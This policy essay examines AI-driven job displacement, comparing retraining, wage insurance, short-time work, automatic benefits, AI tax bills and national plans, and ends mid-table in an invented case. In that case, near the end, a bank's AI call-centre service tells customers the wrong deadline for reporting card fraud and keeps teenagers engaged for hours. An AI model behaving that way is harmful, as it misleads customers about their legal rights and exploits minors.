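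Training works best when it prepares people for particular jobs that employers are trying to fill. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviewed randomised trials of such programmes and found they raised earnings by 12 to 34 per cent, mainly by getting people into better-paid industries. The gains lasted, but the programmes screened applicants and served low-wage workers, so a 50-year-old who has lost a well-paid office job might benefit much less.

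Year Up, one of the best-known programmes of this kind, raised the earnings of low-income young adults for seven years in a randomised trial, according to Social Programs That Work, a website that reviews such evidence. Much of its training has been for work such as computer support and financial operations. AI may soon do a good deal of that work, so even a programme with an excellent record could be training people for jobs that are about to disappear. Its managers would have to keep updating the courses as employers' needs changed.

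### Wage insurance

Wage insurance pays people who take a lower-paid job part of the difference between their old and new wages. Under TAA, workers aged 50 or over could get half the difference for up to two years, with a total limit of $10,000. Someone who went from $50,000 a year to $36,000 would get $7,000 in the first year and the remaining $3,000 in the second. The payment reduces how much income people lose if they accept an available job instead of holding out for one that pays as much as before.

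Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, studied 76,500 workers at about 1,000 firms. They compared people who lost their jobs just after turning 50 with people slightly too young to qualify for wage insurance. Other benefits also become easier to get at 50, so the researchers subtracted the difference at the same age among workers whose firms had failed to qualify for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA).

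Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years. Over four years, they earned over $18,000 more, not counting the payments, than people just too young to qualify, who earned an average of $68,630. Eligible workers did not end up in worse jobs, and the government gained more in taxes and unspent benefits than it paid out.

These are the most impressive results for any of the instruments, though they come from one American scheme and from people close to age 50. Smaller schemes in Canada and Germany produced modest or unclear effects, partly because few people took part. A national scheme might also do less good than the study implies, because when people compete for the same job, a subsidy may change who gets it without creating another.

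The effect was about as large where unemployment was high as where it was low. But D'Amico and Schochet report that after 2009 some older workers who wanted the payments could not find a job. The weak economy also caused long waiting lists for training.

### Paying firms to cut hours

In a short-time work scheme, a firm cuts everyone's hours instead of dismissing people, and the government replaces part of the lost pay. Germany's scheme covers 60 per cent of lost take-home pay, or 67 per cent for parents. If a worker without children takes home €2,000 a month and the firm halves her hours, she gets about €1,000 from the firm and €600 from the state.

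About 1.5 million Germans were on the scheme at its peak in May 2009. German output fell by more than 5 per cent that year, yet unemployment hardly rose, while the American rate reached 10 per cent after a smaller fall in output. The scheme was only part of the reason. Michael Burda and Jennifer Hunt (2011) argued that German firms had hired cautiously before the crisis and so had fewer people to dismiss, and many firms could also give staff time off for overtime they had already worked.

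Alexander Hijzen and Danielle Venn (2011) of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, compared employment in 19 countries, some with such schemes and some without. They estimated that Germany's scheme had saved about 235,000 jobs by the third quarter of 2009. Far more people than that were on the scheme, but many of them would have kept their jobs without it.

Germany also provides some of the best evidence for preparing early. Almut Balleer and colleagues (2016) separated the effects of the scheme's permanent rules from those of the more generous terms the government added during the recession. The permanent rules saved jobs because firms knew in advance that they could count on them, but the added terms had no measurable effect.

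Short-time work suits a temporary fall in orders, when the firm will need the same people again. Giulia Giupponi and Camille Landais (2023) found that the Italian scheme saved many jobs while the subsidy lasted, but that the benefit disappeared once the subsidy ended. If software has permanently taken over half of a claims department's work, the subsidy gives the staff time to look for other jobs, but the government would have to keep paying it indefinitely to keep them all on half hours.

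### Building in a crisis: 2020

When the pandemic closed American businesses in March 2020, about six million people claimed unemployment benefits in one week. The previous record was 695,000, in 1982. Some state offices still used software from the 1970s, and New Jersey's governor publicly asked for volunteers who knew COBOL, a programming language from 1959.

Congress passed a large expansion of unemployment benefits before the end of the month. Some lawmakers wanted to replace each person's lost wages exactly, but many state computers could not do the calculation, so Congress added a flat $600 a week to everyone's benefit. Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra (2020) estimated that 76 per cent of eligible workers could get more from benefits than they had earned at work.

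Congress also created a new benefit for self-employed and gig workers, whom the old system left out. According to the Labor Department's inspector general, states took an average of 38 days to start paying it. They had few ways to check who was applying. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, later estimated fraud across all the unemployment programmes at between $100 billion and $135 billion.

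Even so, the Census Bureau calculated that unemployment benefits kept 5.5 million people out of poverty in 2020. Gates is therefore only partly right that acting late is too late. Congress approved the money within weeks, but the states could not replace their computers or write anti-fraud checks that fast. They could do that work now, and it would be useful in any recession, so uncertainty about AI's effect on jobs is a poor reason to delay it.

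### Benefits that expand automatically

Congress could also decide in advance when extra help should start. Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, proposed a rule in 2019 for sending people money early in a recession. Payments would begin without a vote once the three-month average unemployment rate rose half a percentage point above its lowest level in the previous 12 months.

Suppose Congress used Sahm's rule to decide when to extend unemployment benefits, which most states pay for up to 26 weeks. When the rule's threshold was crossed, anyone who had used up those weeks would get up to 13 more, at $450 a week. The figures below are assumptions chosen to show how the costs compare.

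| | False alarm | Late alarm |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | Unemployment rises briefly and the extra payments run for six months | Job losses are real, but the extra payments start six months late |
| People using up ordinary benefit each month | 150,000 | 400,000 |
| Extra weeks each person would claim | 8 | 13 |
| Amount per person | $3,600 | $5,850 |
| Total | 900,000 people, $3.2 billion | 2.4 million people, $14 billion |

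The false alarm costs taxpayers $3.2 billion, which goes to people who have been out of work for six months. The late alarm leaves 2.4 million families without $14 billion just as their savings run out, though it costs the Treasury nothing. On these numbers, Congress could accept four false alarms to avoid one late one.

Extra benefits might also discourage people from looking for work. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, John Coglianese and Loukas Karabarbounis (2019) studied this by looking at states that got longer benefits after 2008 because of errors in the first unemployment figures, which statisticians later corrected. Comparing those states with others, they estimated that extending benefits from 26 to 99 weeks had raised unemployment by at most 0.3 percentage points. False alarms therefore seem to do little economic harm, though the cuts to TAA after its expensive year in 1980 suggest they may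 do more political harm.

Sahm's rule gave a false alarm in the summer of 2024, when unemployment rose but no recession followed. A worse flaw for AI is that the rule can miss a slow rise in unemployment. It compares the current rate only with those of the previous 12 months, so a climb of 0.4 points a year for five years, from 4 to 6 per cent, would never trigger it. Congress could fix this by also starting the payments whenever unemployment passed a fixed level, such as 5.5 per cent. Because the unemployment rate excludes people who have stopped looking for work, a good trigger would also use the share of adults who have jobs.

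### If there are few new jobs

Gates told Axios that retraining alone would not be enough. If he is right that displaced workers will find few new jobs they can get, some of these instruments would stop working.

| Instrument | Does it depend on new jobs? | What would happen if few appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Early-warning data | No | Officials could still see where help was needed |
| Retraining | Yes, in the field people train for | Trainees would compete for the same few openings |
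| Wage insurance | Yes, though lower-paid jobs will do | Few people could claim it |
| Short-time work | No, but it assumes that the old work will return | It could spread the remaining work, at a permanent cost |
| Automatic benefits | No | They would keep paying, and become a permanent income for many |

A government can act before the argument about new jobs is settled. It could offer wage insurance and job-specific training now, while employers are still hiring, and use automatic benefits to protect against the future Gates fears. The evidence is weaker for a large general retraining programme, which would cost a lot and help only modestly even if the new jobs appeared.

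### Paying for it as tax revenue falls

About three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour, according to Brookings, a research institute in Washington, so the fall in revenue that Gates expects could be large. According to *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans* (Pringle, 2026), he also wants help for people whose hours or wages fall and for places that lose many jobs, which would add to the cost.

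A single worker who earns $50,000 pays about $3,800 in federal income tax, and she and her employer together pay $7,650 in payroll taxes. If AI replaces her and she is out of work for a year, the government loses about $11,450 in revenue and pays $11,700 in unemployment benefits (26 weeks at $450), a total of about $23,000. The total would be $23 billion a year for a million such workers and $230 billion for ten million.

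The government would recover some of that money through other taxes. Her employer saves $53,825 in wages and payroll tax. If all of it became taxable profit, the 21 per cent corporate tax would bring in about $11,300, almost exactly what the government had lost. But the company has to pay for the AI, and if that costs half as much as she did, the tax on the extra profit falls to about $5,650. The other half of the savings goes to the AI supplier, which may owe little tax for years if it can write off heavy spending on data centres. How much revenue the government loses therefore depends on who ends up with the savings and how it taxes them.

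The federal government can borrow through an ordinary recession because revenue recovers when people go back to work. If the job losses are permanent, it would have to cut other spending or tax something other than wages. Gates proposes taxing AI tokens and robots. Leibenluft suggests a fund that grows as displacement does, funded by the businesses that profit most from AI. Congress included a similar trust fund for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) in the Trade Act of 1974, which would have grown with imports, but no administration ever set it up.

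## Is it true that no one has a plan?

Gates writes in his August essay that "there is no plan to ease the entry into the AI era", as quoted by Fortune (2026). In the sentence before, he makes the milder complaint that leaders, experts and communities are not confronting the challenges "adequately". Axios gave a third version, that the world has no "coordinated plan".

The differences affect what governments should do next. A government with no plan has to start from nothing, while one whose plan is too small mainly needs money. If several ministries have made good plans without consulting each other, someone has to coordinate them, and Gates wants his national body to do that. Bryson objected that most countries had already started this work, so the claim that no plan exists looked doubtful from the beginning.

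### What would count as a plan

A government can publish a document called a plan and still have nothing to offer a clerk who loses her job. A plan for the AI transition should have at least:

- an owner with the authority to make other departments act
- a budget
- a scenario in which AI displaces a large share of workers
- triggers, meaning conditions set in advance that start or expand the help
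- coverage of more than one policy field, such as tax and benefits as well as training

Gates's own standard is looser. He asks governments to handle the problem "holistically", which covers only who is in charge and the range of fields involved. The test here adds a budget, a scenario and triggers because Trade Adjustment Assistance for American workers had an owner and a clear purpose for decades, but never enough money or reach when large job losses came.

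### The Trump administration

The US government had a written plan a year before Gates made his proposal. President Trump published his AI Action Plan in July 2025, and the Department of Labor listed what it would do under the plan. It would set up a research hub to track jobs created and lost, study wages and carry out "scenario planning". It would pay for rapid retraining of people displaced by AI, and explain how states and others could use federal money to train workers before they lost their jobs. It would also test new routes into entry-level work, where the Stanford economists have since found the clearest damage.

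Trump added no money for the retraining. He told the department to pay for it from available discretionary funds, HR Dive reported, so the money would have to come from budgets Congress had already approved for other things.

The hub has been delayed. Keith Sonderling, then deputy labor secretary, said in *The Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan is bringing agility to America’s workforce* that he planned to open it in January 2026. In April an official told FedScoop that he could not give a launch date. By July the US Department of Labor had signed up 41 founding partners, listed in its *AI workforce hub*, but still described the hub's work in the future tense. The partners include UKG and Workday, whose payroll software could show a fall in hiring that lay-off notices would miss.

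Sonderling, by then acting labor secretary, told Axios, "The government does not have the data," in an interview published the same day as Gates's essay (*Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data*, 2026). OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon had agreed to share theirs, and he promised to publish the findings. This is real progress on tracking, but participation is voluntary, and some of the companies sell the software that might replace workers.

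Training is the other part of the administration's policy. Sonderling counted 530,000 active apprentices, about halfway to Trump's goal. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the wider training system a "patchwork" and notes that federal auditors raised concerns about overlapping programmes in 2000, 2011 and 2019.

A larger gap is that the officials in charge don't expect the problem Gates describes. Sonderling wrote in November 2025 that the greatest challenge for workers "will likely not be job loss" but the speed of change, and in August he predicted new jobs and more work done with AI's help. He may be right, but officials who expect this have little reason to plan for ten million people needing help in the same year.

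### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have been more worried, but until this summer they mostly proposed to collect information. *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, examined six bills introduced between March 2025 and March 2026. The bills mainly aimed to improve data and increase training. GovAI's researchers doubted that anyone could reliably attribute lay-offs to AI, and thought a fuller response would include planning for drastic change and policies that could be expanded quickly.

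The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, sponsored by Democrat Mark Warner and Republican Josh Hawley, is an example of the mismatch between the predicted problem and the proposed response. Hawley said experts projected that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within five years (Office of Senator Warner, 2025). The bill would require major companies and federal agencies to report AI-related job losses every quarter.

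New York has already tried something similar. Since March 2025 the state has asked employers to tick a box on their mass lay-off notices if automation was a cause. Bloomberg reported early in 2026 that none of the first 160 or so companies to file had ticked it. Employers have little to gain by doing so, and many may not know how much of a cut was due to automation.

The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, from two Republican and two Democratic senators, would improve official forecasts of automation and study rapid retraining. The experts in Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) thought AI might mostly change people's tasks rather than cause mass unemployment. That is a fair reason to measure first. Another bill, the Economy of the Future Commission Act, would give the question to a commission.

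Some lawmakers have gone beyond measurement. According to Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026), Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator, was preparing two bills in February. One would tax AI companies' revenue to pay for retraining, with a living stipend and health benefits, and subsidise local governments to hire displaced workers. The other included a trigger that would require federal grant programmes, lenders and regulators to put jobs first in their decisions if unemployment stayed above 5.5 per cent for two quarters.

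Warner followed in July with a proposal for a temporary fund to help workers and employers through the transition. He would finance it from AI infrastructure to avoid taxing the use of AI, according to the Office of Senator Warner's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act* (2026). *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) lists other proposals, including a tax credit for employers who train staff in AI and Senator Bernie Sanders's one-time 50 per cent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which would give Americans shares in the companies.

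### The Casar bill

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, came closest to what Gates asked for. On 6 August, 20 days before Gates's proposal, he introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) in the U.S. Congress. The bill would tax large AI companies and use the money to create jobs through a new Work Protection Administration inside the Labor Department.

A company would pay the higher of two amounts, either 2 per cent of the market value of the tokens it processes or 3 per cent of its revenue from AI services, including some dealings with affiliates. Casar told The New York Times, in an interview excerpted by TaxProf Blog, that using two measures would stop companies from escaping the tax by redefining a token.

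It would also limit the benefit of giving AI away. Suppose a company processes tokens worth $300 million but charges customers only $100 million. It would owe $3 million based on revenue but $6 million based on tokens, so it would pay $6 million. If it had charged full price, it would have owed $9 million.

Open-weight models need different treatment because the developer may earn nothing from a copy that someone else runs. Under the bill described in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), a company that deploys such a model to reduce its workforce costs would pay the tax. This is sensible in principle but hard to enforce, since the tax authority would need to know why the company deployed the model.

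The starting rates apply while unemployment is at or below 5 per cent, and they increase when unemployment is higher. According to the summary of provisions in PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, the bill uses U-4, a broader official measure of unemployment. U-4 also counts people who want a job and have looked for one within the past year, but have stopped looking because they think there is none for them.

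Nobody would have to prove that AI caused a particular job loss, which is a big improvement on Trade Adjustment Assistance. But AI companies would also pay more in an ordinary recession. The rate would also depend on figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, whose commissioner Trump fired in 2025 after accusing her, without evidence, of rigging them. A tax tied to those figures would make them even more tempting to attack.

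States, cities, schools and nonprofits would compete for grants in 17 fields, including child care, housing and local news. The people they hired would work at least 30 hours a week, with health cover and 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. A human would have to perform the main duties of each job. This is a less restrictive version of Human Reserved, since the government would pay for human work without banning machines from it. Casar compares relying on training alone to "offering swimming lessons on the Titanic", and prefers jobs to a basic income.

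The bill's weakness is that it would raise too little money. If covered companies sold $100 billion of AI services a year, the 3 per cent rate would raise $3 billion, enough for 40,000 jobs at an assumed $75,000 each, including benefits. Casar answers that revenue would grow as companies used more AI, but at these rates it would grow far too little. The AI that replaces the $50,000 worker from the last section costs her employer about $27,000 a year. The tax on that would be about $800, or roughly 1 per cent of the cost of a new job for her.

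The tax would also apply to AI sales that displace no workers, and the rate would climb with unemployment. But on these figures, if the forecasts of mass job loss are right, the tax would still have to rise enormously, or Congress would have to add other money, before the programme could employ millions. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, points out that the tax would raise little if those forecasts are wrong.

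The bill went to two House committees and had gained one more sponsor, Ro Khanna, by late August. It will expire if it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

### Britain

Britain has gone further than the United States in making someone responsible for preparing for the AI transition. The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), a research group, says it recommended a dedicated unit at the centre of government in January 2025. A year later the government set up an AI and the Future of Work Unit, with a panel of advisers from business and trade unions. The unit is meant to track AI's effect on jobs and advise ministers when new policies are needed, according to *New cross-government AI and Future of Work Unit launched* (Markson, 2026). It also leads a cross-department programme to prepare the labour market.

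But the government put the unit in the technology department, which can ask the Treasury for money but cannot spend it on the Treasury's behalf. The unit's advice could trigger a response if ministers had agreed on the conditions for one. So far they have published research instead. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026) states that the evidence did not yet answer many of the most important policy questions, and gives this as one reason for creating the unit.

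Most of the practical help is training. The UK government says it wants to teach AI skills to 10 million workers by 2030, nearly a third of the workforce, and that the first million courses took about seven months. In June it added a £200 million fund for AI skills and business adoption (Computer Weekly, *UK government pumps £200m into AI skills and adoption*, 2026). Spread over 10 million workers, that would be £20 each, which may pay for a short online course but not for retraining a paralegal for a new career.

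Ministers have noticed the problems in entry-level work. An Early Careers Jobs Alliance will study how this work is changing and help employers redesign junior roles, starting with technology companies. According to SME Web (2026), official research published alongside it found that hiring in April 2026 was 14 per cent lower than a year earlier. The figure covers all hiring, so it reflects the state of the economy as well as AI.

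### The European Union, China and Singapore

The EU has had a fund for displaced workers since 2007. Under the current rules, a government can apply when a company dismisses at least 200 workers within four months, whether the cause is imports, automation or something else. Workers therefore avoid the disputes over causes that crippled the American trade programme. But in 2024 EU governments cut the fund's ceiling from €186 million a year to €30 million, in 2018 prices. If 100,000 people lost their jobs to AI in one year, that would be €300 each. If a firm only stopped hiring graduates, its government could not apply, because nobody would have been dismissed.

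China has been more explicit about wanting both to adopt AI rapidly and to protect jobs. The State Council, its cabinet, issued "AI Plus" guidelines in August 2025 that aim for more than 70 per cent uptake of AI devices and agents by 2027. Under the guidelines, officials are also to assess the risks to employment and steer innovation towards uses that create jobs. In January 2026 the labour ministry said it was preparing a policy on AI's effect on work.

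Chinese labour law may matter more than any of this in the short run. In a case that Beijing's authorities published in December 2025, a company dismissed a map data collector because it had switched to AI. Arbitrators ruled the dismissal unlawful because adopting AI was the company's own choice, not an unforeseeable change in circumstances. The ruling makes the employer bear some of the cost of the transition, but it doesn't help people the company never hires.

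Singapore is probably the strongest candidate for a country with a plan. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong announced in February 2026 that he would chair a National AI Council, which puts the country's AI policy under someone other ministers can hardly ignore. Singapore also had financial support in place for people who lose their jobs. Workers over 40 who take a long full-time course can receive half their previous pay, up to S$3,000 a month, for up to two years. Lower- and middle-income workers who lose their jobs can get up to S$6,000 over six months while they look for new ones.

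These payments would grow automatically as more people qualified. Singapore still relies on displaced workers finding new jobs, with training to help them. That approach has been reasonable for a small country with low unemployment, but Gates thinks it will fail.

### What companies and private groups propose

AI companies have written about large-scale job displacement more openly than most governments. OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, published a few months before Gates's essay, proposed a public wealth fund that would give citizens a share of AI's gains, trials of a 32-hour week without a pay cut, and benefits that expand automatically when measures of disruption pass a set level. Forrest and Caravello, two lawyers who host a podcast on AI, referred their listeners back to the OpenAI paper when they discussed Gates's ideas in *Bill Gates on the “Turbulent AI Era”*.

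Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact*, published in October 2025, sorted its proposals by scenario. It listed training grants for almost any scenario, taxes on computing or tokens for moderate disruption, and national wealth funds for fast and severe disruption. This is close to how a government ought to plan, because the size of the response depends on the size of the loss.

A company cannot pass a tax or pay unemployment benefit, and it can drop an idea that becomes expensive. Amodei has suggested a 3 per cent tax on revenue from the use of AI models, while admitting it would be against his own economic interest. When Osmonbekov asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether they supported the taxes before Congress, neither answered.

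Private money has started to fill part of the gap. In June, a bipartisan nonprofit called RAISE US launched with more than $500 million for education and training, and it chose to work with states and large employers rather than the federal government, according to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026). That is a large sum for a charity, but it would pay a $75,000 salary to fewer than 7,000 people for one year.

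A task force run by Nvidia and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, released the newest American proposal in early December. Its members made 19 recommendations and wanted action on them within 12 to 24 months, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action* (2026). The recommendations include paid residencies for people starting a career, changes to unemployment insurance and an AI Prosperity Fund of unspecified size. The members also want adjustment assistance specifically for AI, which could revive the old problem of making workers prove why they lost their jobs.

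### Laws for accidents and misuse

Governments have planned much more thoroughly for dangerous AI models than for lost jobs. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks.

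New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the usual reporting deadline to 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

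The EU AI Act is broader. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report incidents to the European Commission, which can impose fines. The act also treats software used to select or dismiss workers as high-risk, and employers will have to tell staff before using it on them. But it doesn't require employers to report replacing workers with AI.

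California's definition of catastrophe has the same limit. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Job losses don't count, even if a company's model put 50,000 clerks out of work.

These laws specify who is responsible, by when, and what triggers action, so they are strong evidence against the claim that nobody has any plan for AI. They also partly address Gates's complaint that governments lack criteria for dangerous models, although the American laws let each developer write most of its own criteria. They don't address his first worry, AI's effect on work.

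### Which version of the claim holds

Gates repeated his charge in September, telling Reuters that no government had looked into AI nearly as deeply as it needed to, in an interview that The Straits Times published as *Governments worldwide are way behind on AI, says Bill Gates* (2026). The article includes no response from any government.

A British minister, Andrew Western, had given a partial answer a week earlier, when a member of Parliament asked what his department was doing about displacement. Western cited the training programme, work placements for young people and a new AI Economics Institute that would help the government "respond to labour market shocks", according to the UK Parliament's *Employment* (2026), but he did not say what the response would be. In October the British finance ministry announced a further package. The summary at the top of HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils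 Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists help for every area, support for home-grown AI firms and protection against threats, but does not mention displaced workers.

The American answer was blunter, since Trump was by then calling claims of serious harm from AI a "hoax".

| Candidate | Owner with authority | Money for workers | Large displacement considered | Triggers | More than one field |
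|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump administration | Labor Department, over its own programmes | Existing funds | Scenario planning promised, but officials expect few losses | None announced | Mostly data and training |
| Casar bill (not law) | New agency in the Labor Department | AI tax, far too small for mass unemployment | Yes | Tax rate rises with unemployment | Tax, jobs, data and training |
| Britain | Unit in the technology department | Mainly training | Under study | Unit advises when to act, with no set level | Yes |
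| European Union | Commission and national governments | About €30 million a year in the displacement fund | No | 200 dismissals | Separate laws and funds |
| China | State Council | No sum in the guidelines | Officials told to assess the risk | None in the guidelines | Yes |
| Singapore | Council chaired by the prime minister | Substantial payments to individuals | Relies on people finding new jobs | Individual job loss | Yes |
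| OpenAI and Anthropic | None | None | Yes | Proposed by OpenAI | Yes |

Taken literally, Gates's claim that nobody has a coordinated plan was false when he wrote it, because Singapore had one. The claim is fair for the United States, where responsibility is scattered, but harsh on Britain, which has a unit responsible for coordination.

It is true that none of these governments has an adequate plan for the job losses Gates expects. Those who seriously consider large displacement are mostly companies and legislators without the power to act on it, while the governments with that power have budgeted for a much milder change. Singapore comes closest, but even its generous training allowance is based on the assumption that jobs will be available when people finish their courses.

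Whether this is negligence depends on the forecast. A government that expects AI to change jobs slowly can reasonably start with data and training, and employment figures so far give some support to that forecast. Having no trigger for further action is much harder to defend, because a government loses almost nothing by deciding now what it would do at 6 or 8 per cent unemployment, even if the rate stays at 4.

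This also makes Gates's remedy less complete than he suggests. A national coordinating body could write the missing scenarios and propose the triggers, but in most countries the legislature would still have to approve the money.

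## Would a new national body do better than existing agencies?

Gates compares preparing for AI with the reorganisation of the US government after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and thinks AI will demand far more. The comparison is useful because, within four years of the attacks, the government tried a White House coordinator, a merged department, a temporary commission and a new intelligence chief, and all four now have a track record.

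### What the reorganisation after 2001 did

In October 2001 President George W. Bush opened an Office of Homeland Security in the White House under Tom Ridge, who had been governor of Pennsylvania. Ridge could call meetings and give advice, but he controlled no agency's budget. When he proposed merging the agencies that guard the border, the departments that ran them resisted. He also declined to testify before Congress, saying he was a presidential adviser. By June 2002 Bush wanted a full department, and Congress created one that November.

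The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) took over 22 agencies with about 170,000 staff, most of them on 1 March 2003. They included the Customs Service and the Secret Service from the Treasury, the immigration service from the Justice Department, and the Coast Guard and the new airport screeners from the Transportation Department. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which handles disaster relief and had been independent, also became part of DHS. The FBI and the CIA stayed out, although their failure to share information before the 11 September attacks was a main reason for the reorganisation.

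The merger did some good. Travellers landing in the United States used to face separate immigration, customs and agriculture inspectors, and DHS trained its officers to make the first check for all three.

Merging the offices behind those officers took much longer. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, had expected the merger to take five to seven years. In 2003 it put DHS on its High-Risk List of government operations that need close watching. GAO's *Department of Homeland Security* (2005) credited the department with some progress but found it still needed a comprehensive approach to integration. Two years later, UPI (2007) reported that the auditors had found no overall strategy, timeline or dedicated team for the merger.

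In 2013 GAO narrowed its warning about the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to management functions such as personnel, purchasing and IT, because the rest of the department had improved considerably. In November 2015 the department's financial auditor found a material weakness in computer security for the 12th year running, according to GAO's *DHS Management*. GAO's *Department of Homeland Security* (2021) reported that DHS had met three of the five conditions for leaving GAO's high-risk list. In 2025 the department's IT and financial management were still on the list.

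More seriously, the merger had weakened FEMA before Hurricane Katrina hit in August 2005. The agency would have struggled with a storm of that size anyway, but it had lost money, experienced staff and much of its planning work to the new Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Congress restored some of FEMA's independence in 2006. The merger didn't simplify congressional oversight either. The 9/11 Commission counted 88 committees and subcommittees with some authority over DHS.

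A new agency can act quickly if it has one job. In November 2001 Congress created the Transportation Security Administration and gave it a year to put federal screeners in the country's commercial airports. The agency hired more than 40,000 people and met the deadline, although its recruitment contract grew from $104 million to $741 million.

The creation of DHS supports Gates's claim that reorganising a government takes years, but it is also a reason not to do it by merging agencies. A department for AI would have to absorb people from even more fields than DHS did, and it would be sorting out payroll systems during the years when Gates expects the worst disruption. Ridge's experience is a reason not to rely on a coordinator who can only make requests of agencies.

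### Other forms a national body could take

A government could leave its agencies where they are and put a small office above them with power over their budgets. The nearest American precedent is the Director of National Intelligence, a post Congress created in December 2004 on the 9/11 Commission's advice. The director draws up a combined budget for the national intelligence agencies and sets their priorities, but most of the agencies still belong to other departments.

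The law keeps that power narrow. Without an agency head's consent, the director can move only amounts that are below both $150 million a year and 5 per cent of the agency's intelligence budget. An agency with a $2 billion intelligence budget could therefore lose just under $100 million a year.

The director's office has set common standards for analysis and made experience in another agency a normal requirement for promotion to senior posts. It has been weaker in open disputes. In 2009 Dennis Blair, then the director, tried to choose the top American intelligence officer in some foreign capitals. The CIA resisted, the White House sided with the CIA, and Blair left office a year later. In December 2009 a man carried a bomb onto a flight to Detroit. The Senate Intelligence Committee later identified 14 failures, some of them at the counterterrorism centre that reported to the director. Budget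 power helps the director with routine work, but in disputes the director also needs the president's support.

A council of agency heads is easier to set up, since no agency loses staff or money. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which has ten voting members, including the treasury secretary, who chairs it. The council can place a large financial company under the Federal Reserve's supervision by a two-thirds vote that includes the chair. It did this to four companies in 2013 and 2014. MetLife then challenged the decision in court and won, and the council released the other three, the last in 2018.

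The council has had more success with public pressure. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was deadlocked over money market funds, which savers treat almost like bank accounts. The council published its own proposals, and the SEC tightened its rules in 2014. The new rules did not prevent another run on the funds in March 2020.

Finally, a temporary commission can study a problem and then close. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, with 15 members under the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, reported in March 2021. Congress put many of its smaller recommendations into defence laws, but its proposal for a technology council led by the vice president was not adopted. The commission closed in October 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, so it could not advise anyone when the public became interested in AI. The 9/11 Commission had better timing,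 and Congress acted on its main proposal for the intelligence agencies within five months of its report.

The small office best fits the wording of the December letter. Gates wants a single point of accountability that, in Fried's account, could direct other agencies. A commission cannot direct anyone, while a council has no single person to hold accountable. But press accounts of the letter do not mention control over budgets, and without it the new office could have the same weakness as the Office of Homeland Security.

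### What Washington already has

In August nobody was in charge of AI policy at the White House. On 4 October President Trump gave the job to Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, as head of a new "Super Intelligence Force". The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) also lists the vice president and the treasury secretary as members.

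The force is a council with a commission's deadline. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to answer, which takes it to mid-February 2027. According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, it ordered a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk:

- cybersecurity and critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and technology with both civilian and military uses
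- control of models and accountability for them

The list does not include jobs or children. Clayton knows the precedents firsthand because he runs the intelligence office, which is already a full-time job, and sat on the financial stability council when he chaired the SEC.

Gates asked Congress for a central body two months after Trump set up the task force. He had a practical reason to ask Congress, since any president could dissolve the task force but would need Congress to abolish a body created by law.

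The government's AI testing centre is part of the Commerce Department, which recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, and it has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

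Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that three of the centre's senior officials will move to the White House. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. This is some evidence for Gates's complaint about divided responsibility, although it comes from one side of the dispute.

Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, want the agencies to keep their separate jobs, with the White House coordinating them and making sure the work gets done. In October they urged Clayton to make sure that CAISSI had enough money and experts, and that the Energy Department and the national laboratories could test models too, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. They also want qualified outside testers.

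### An invented case: the bank's call centre

This case is invented, but the agencies and their powers are real. A large national bank closes a call centre, dismisses its 400 staff and buys an AI service from a software company to take the calls. The service tells some customers that they have ten days to report a fraudulent card payment, when federal law generally gives them 60 days from the bank statement. It also talks to 15-year-olds with teen accounts, some of whom stay on for hours because it is friendly.

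| Agency | What it would see | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
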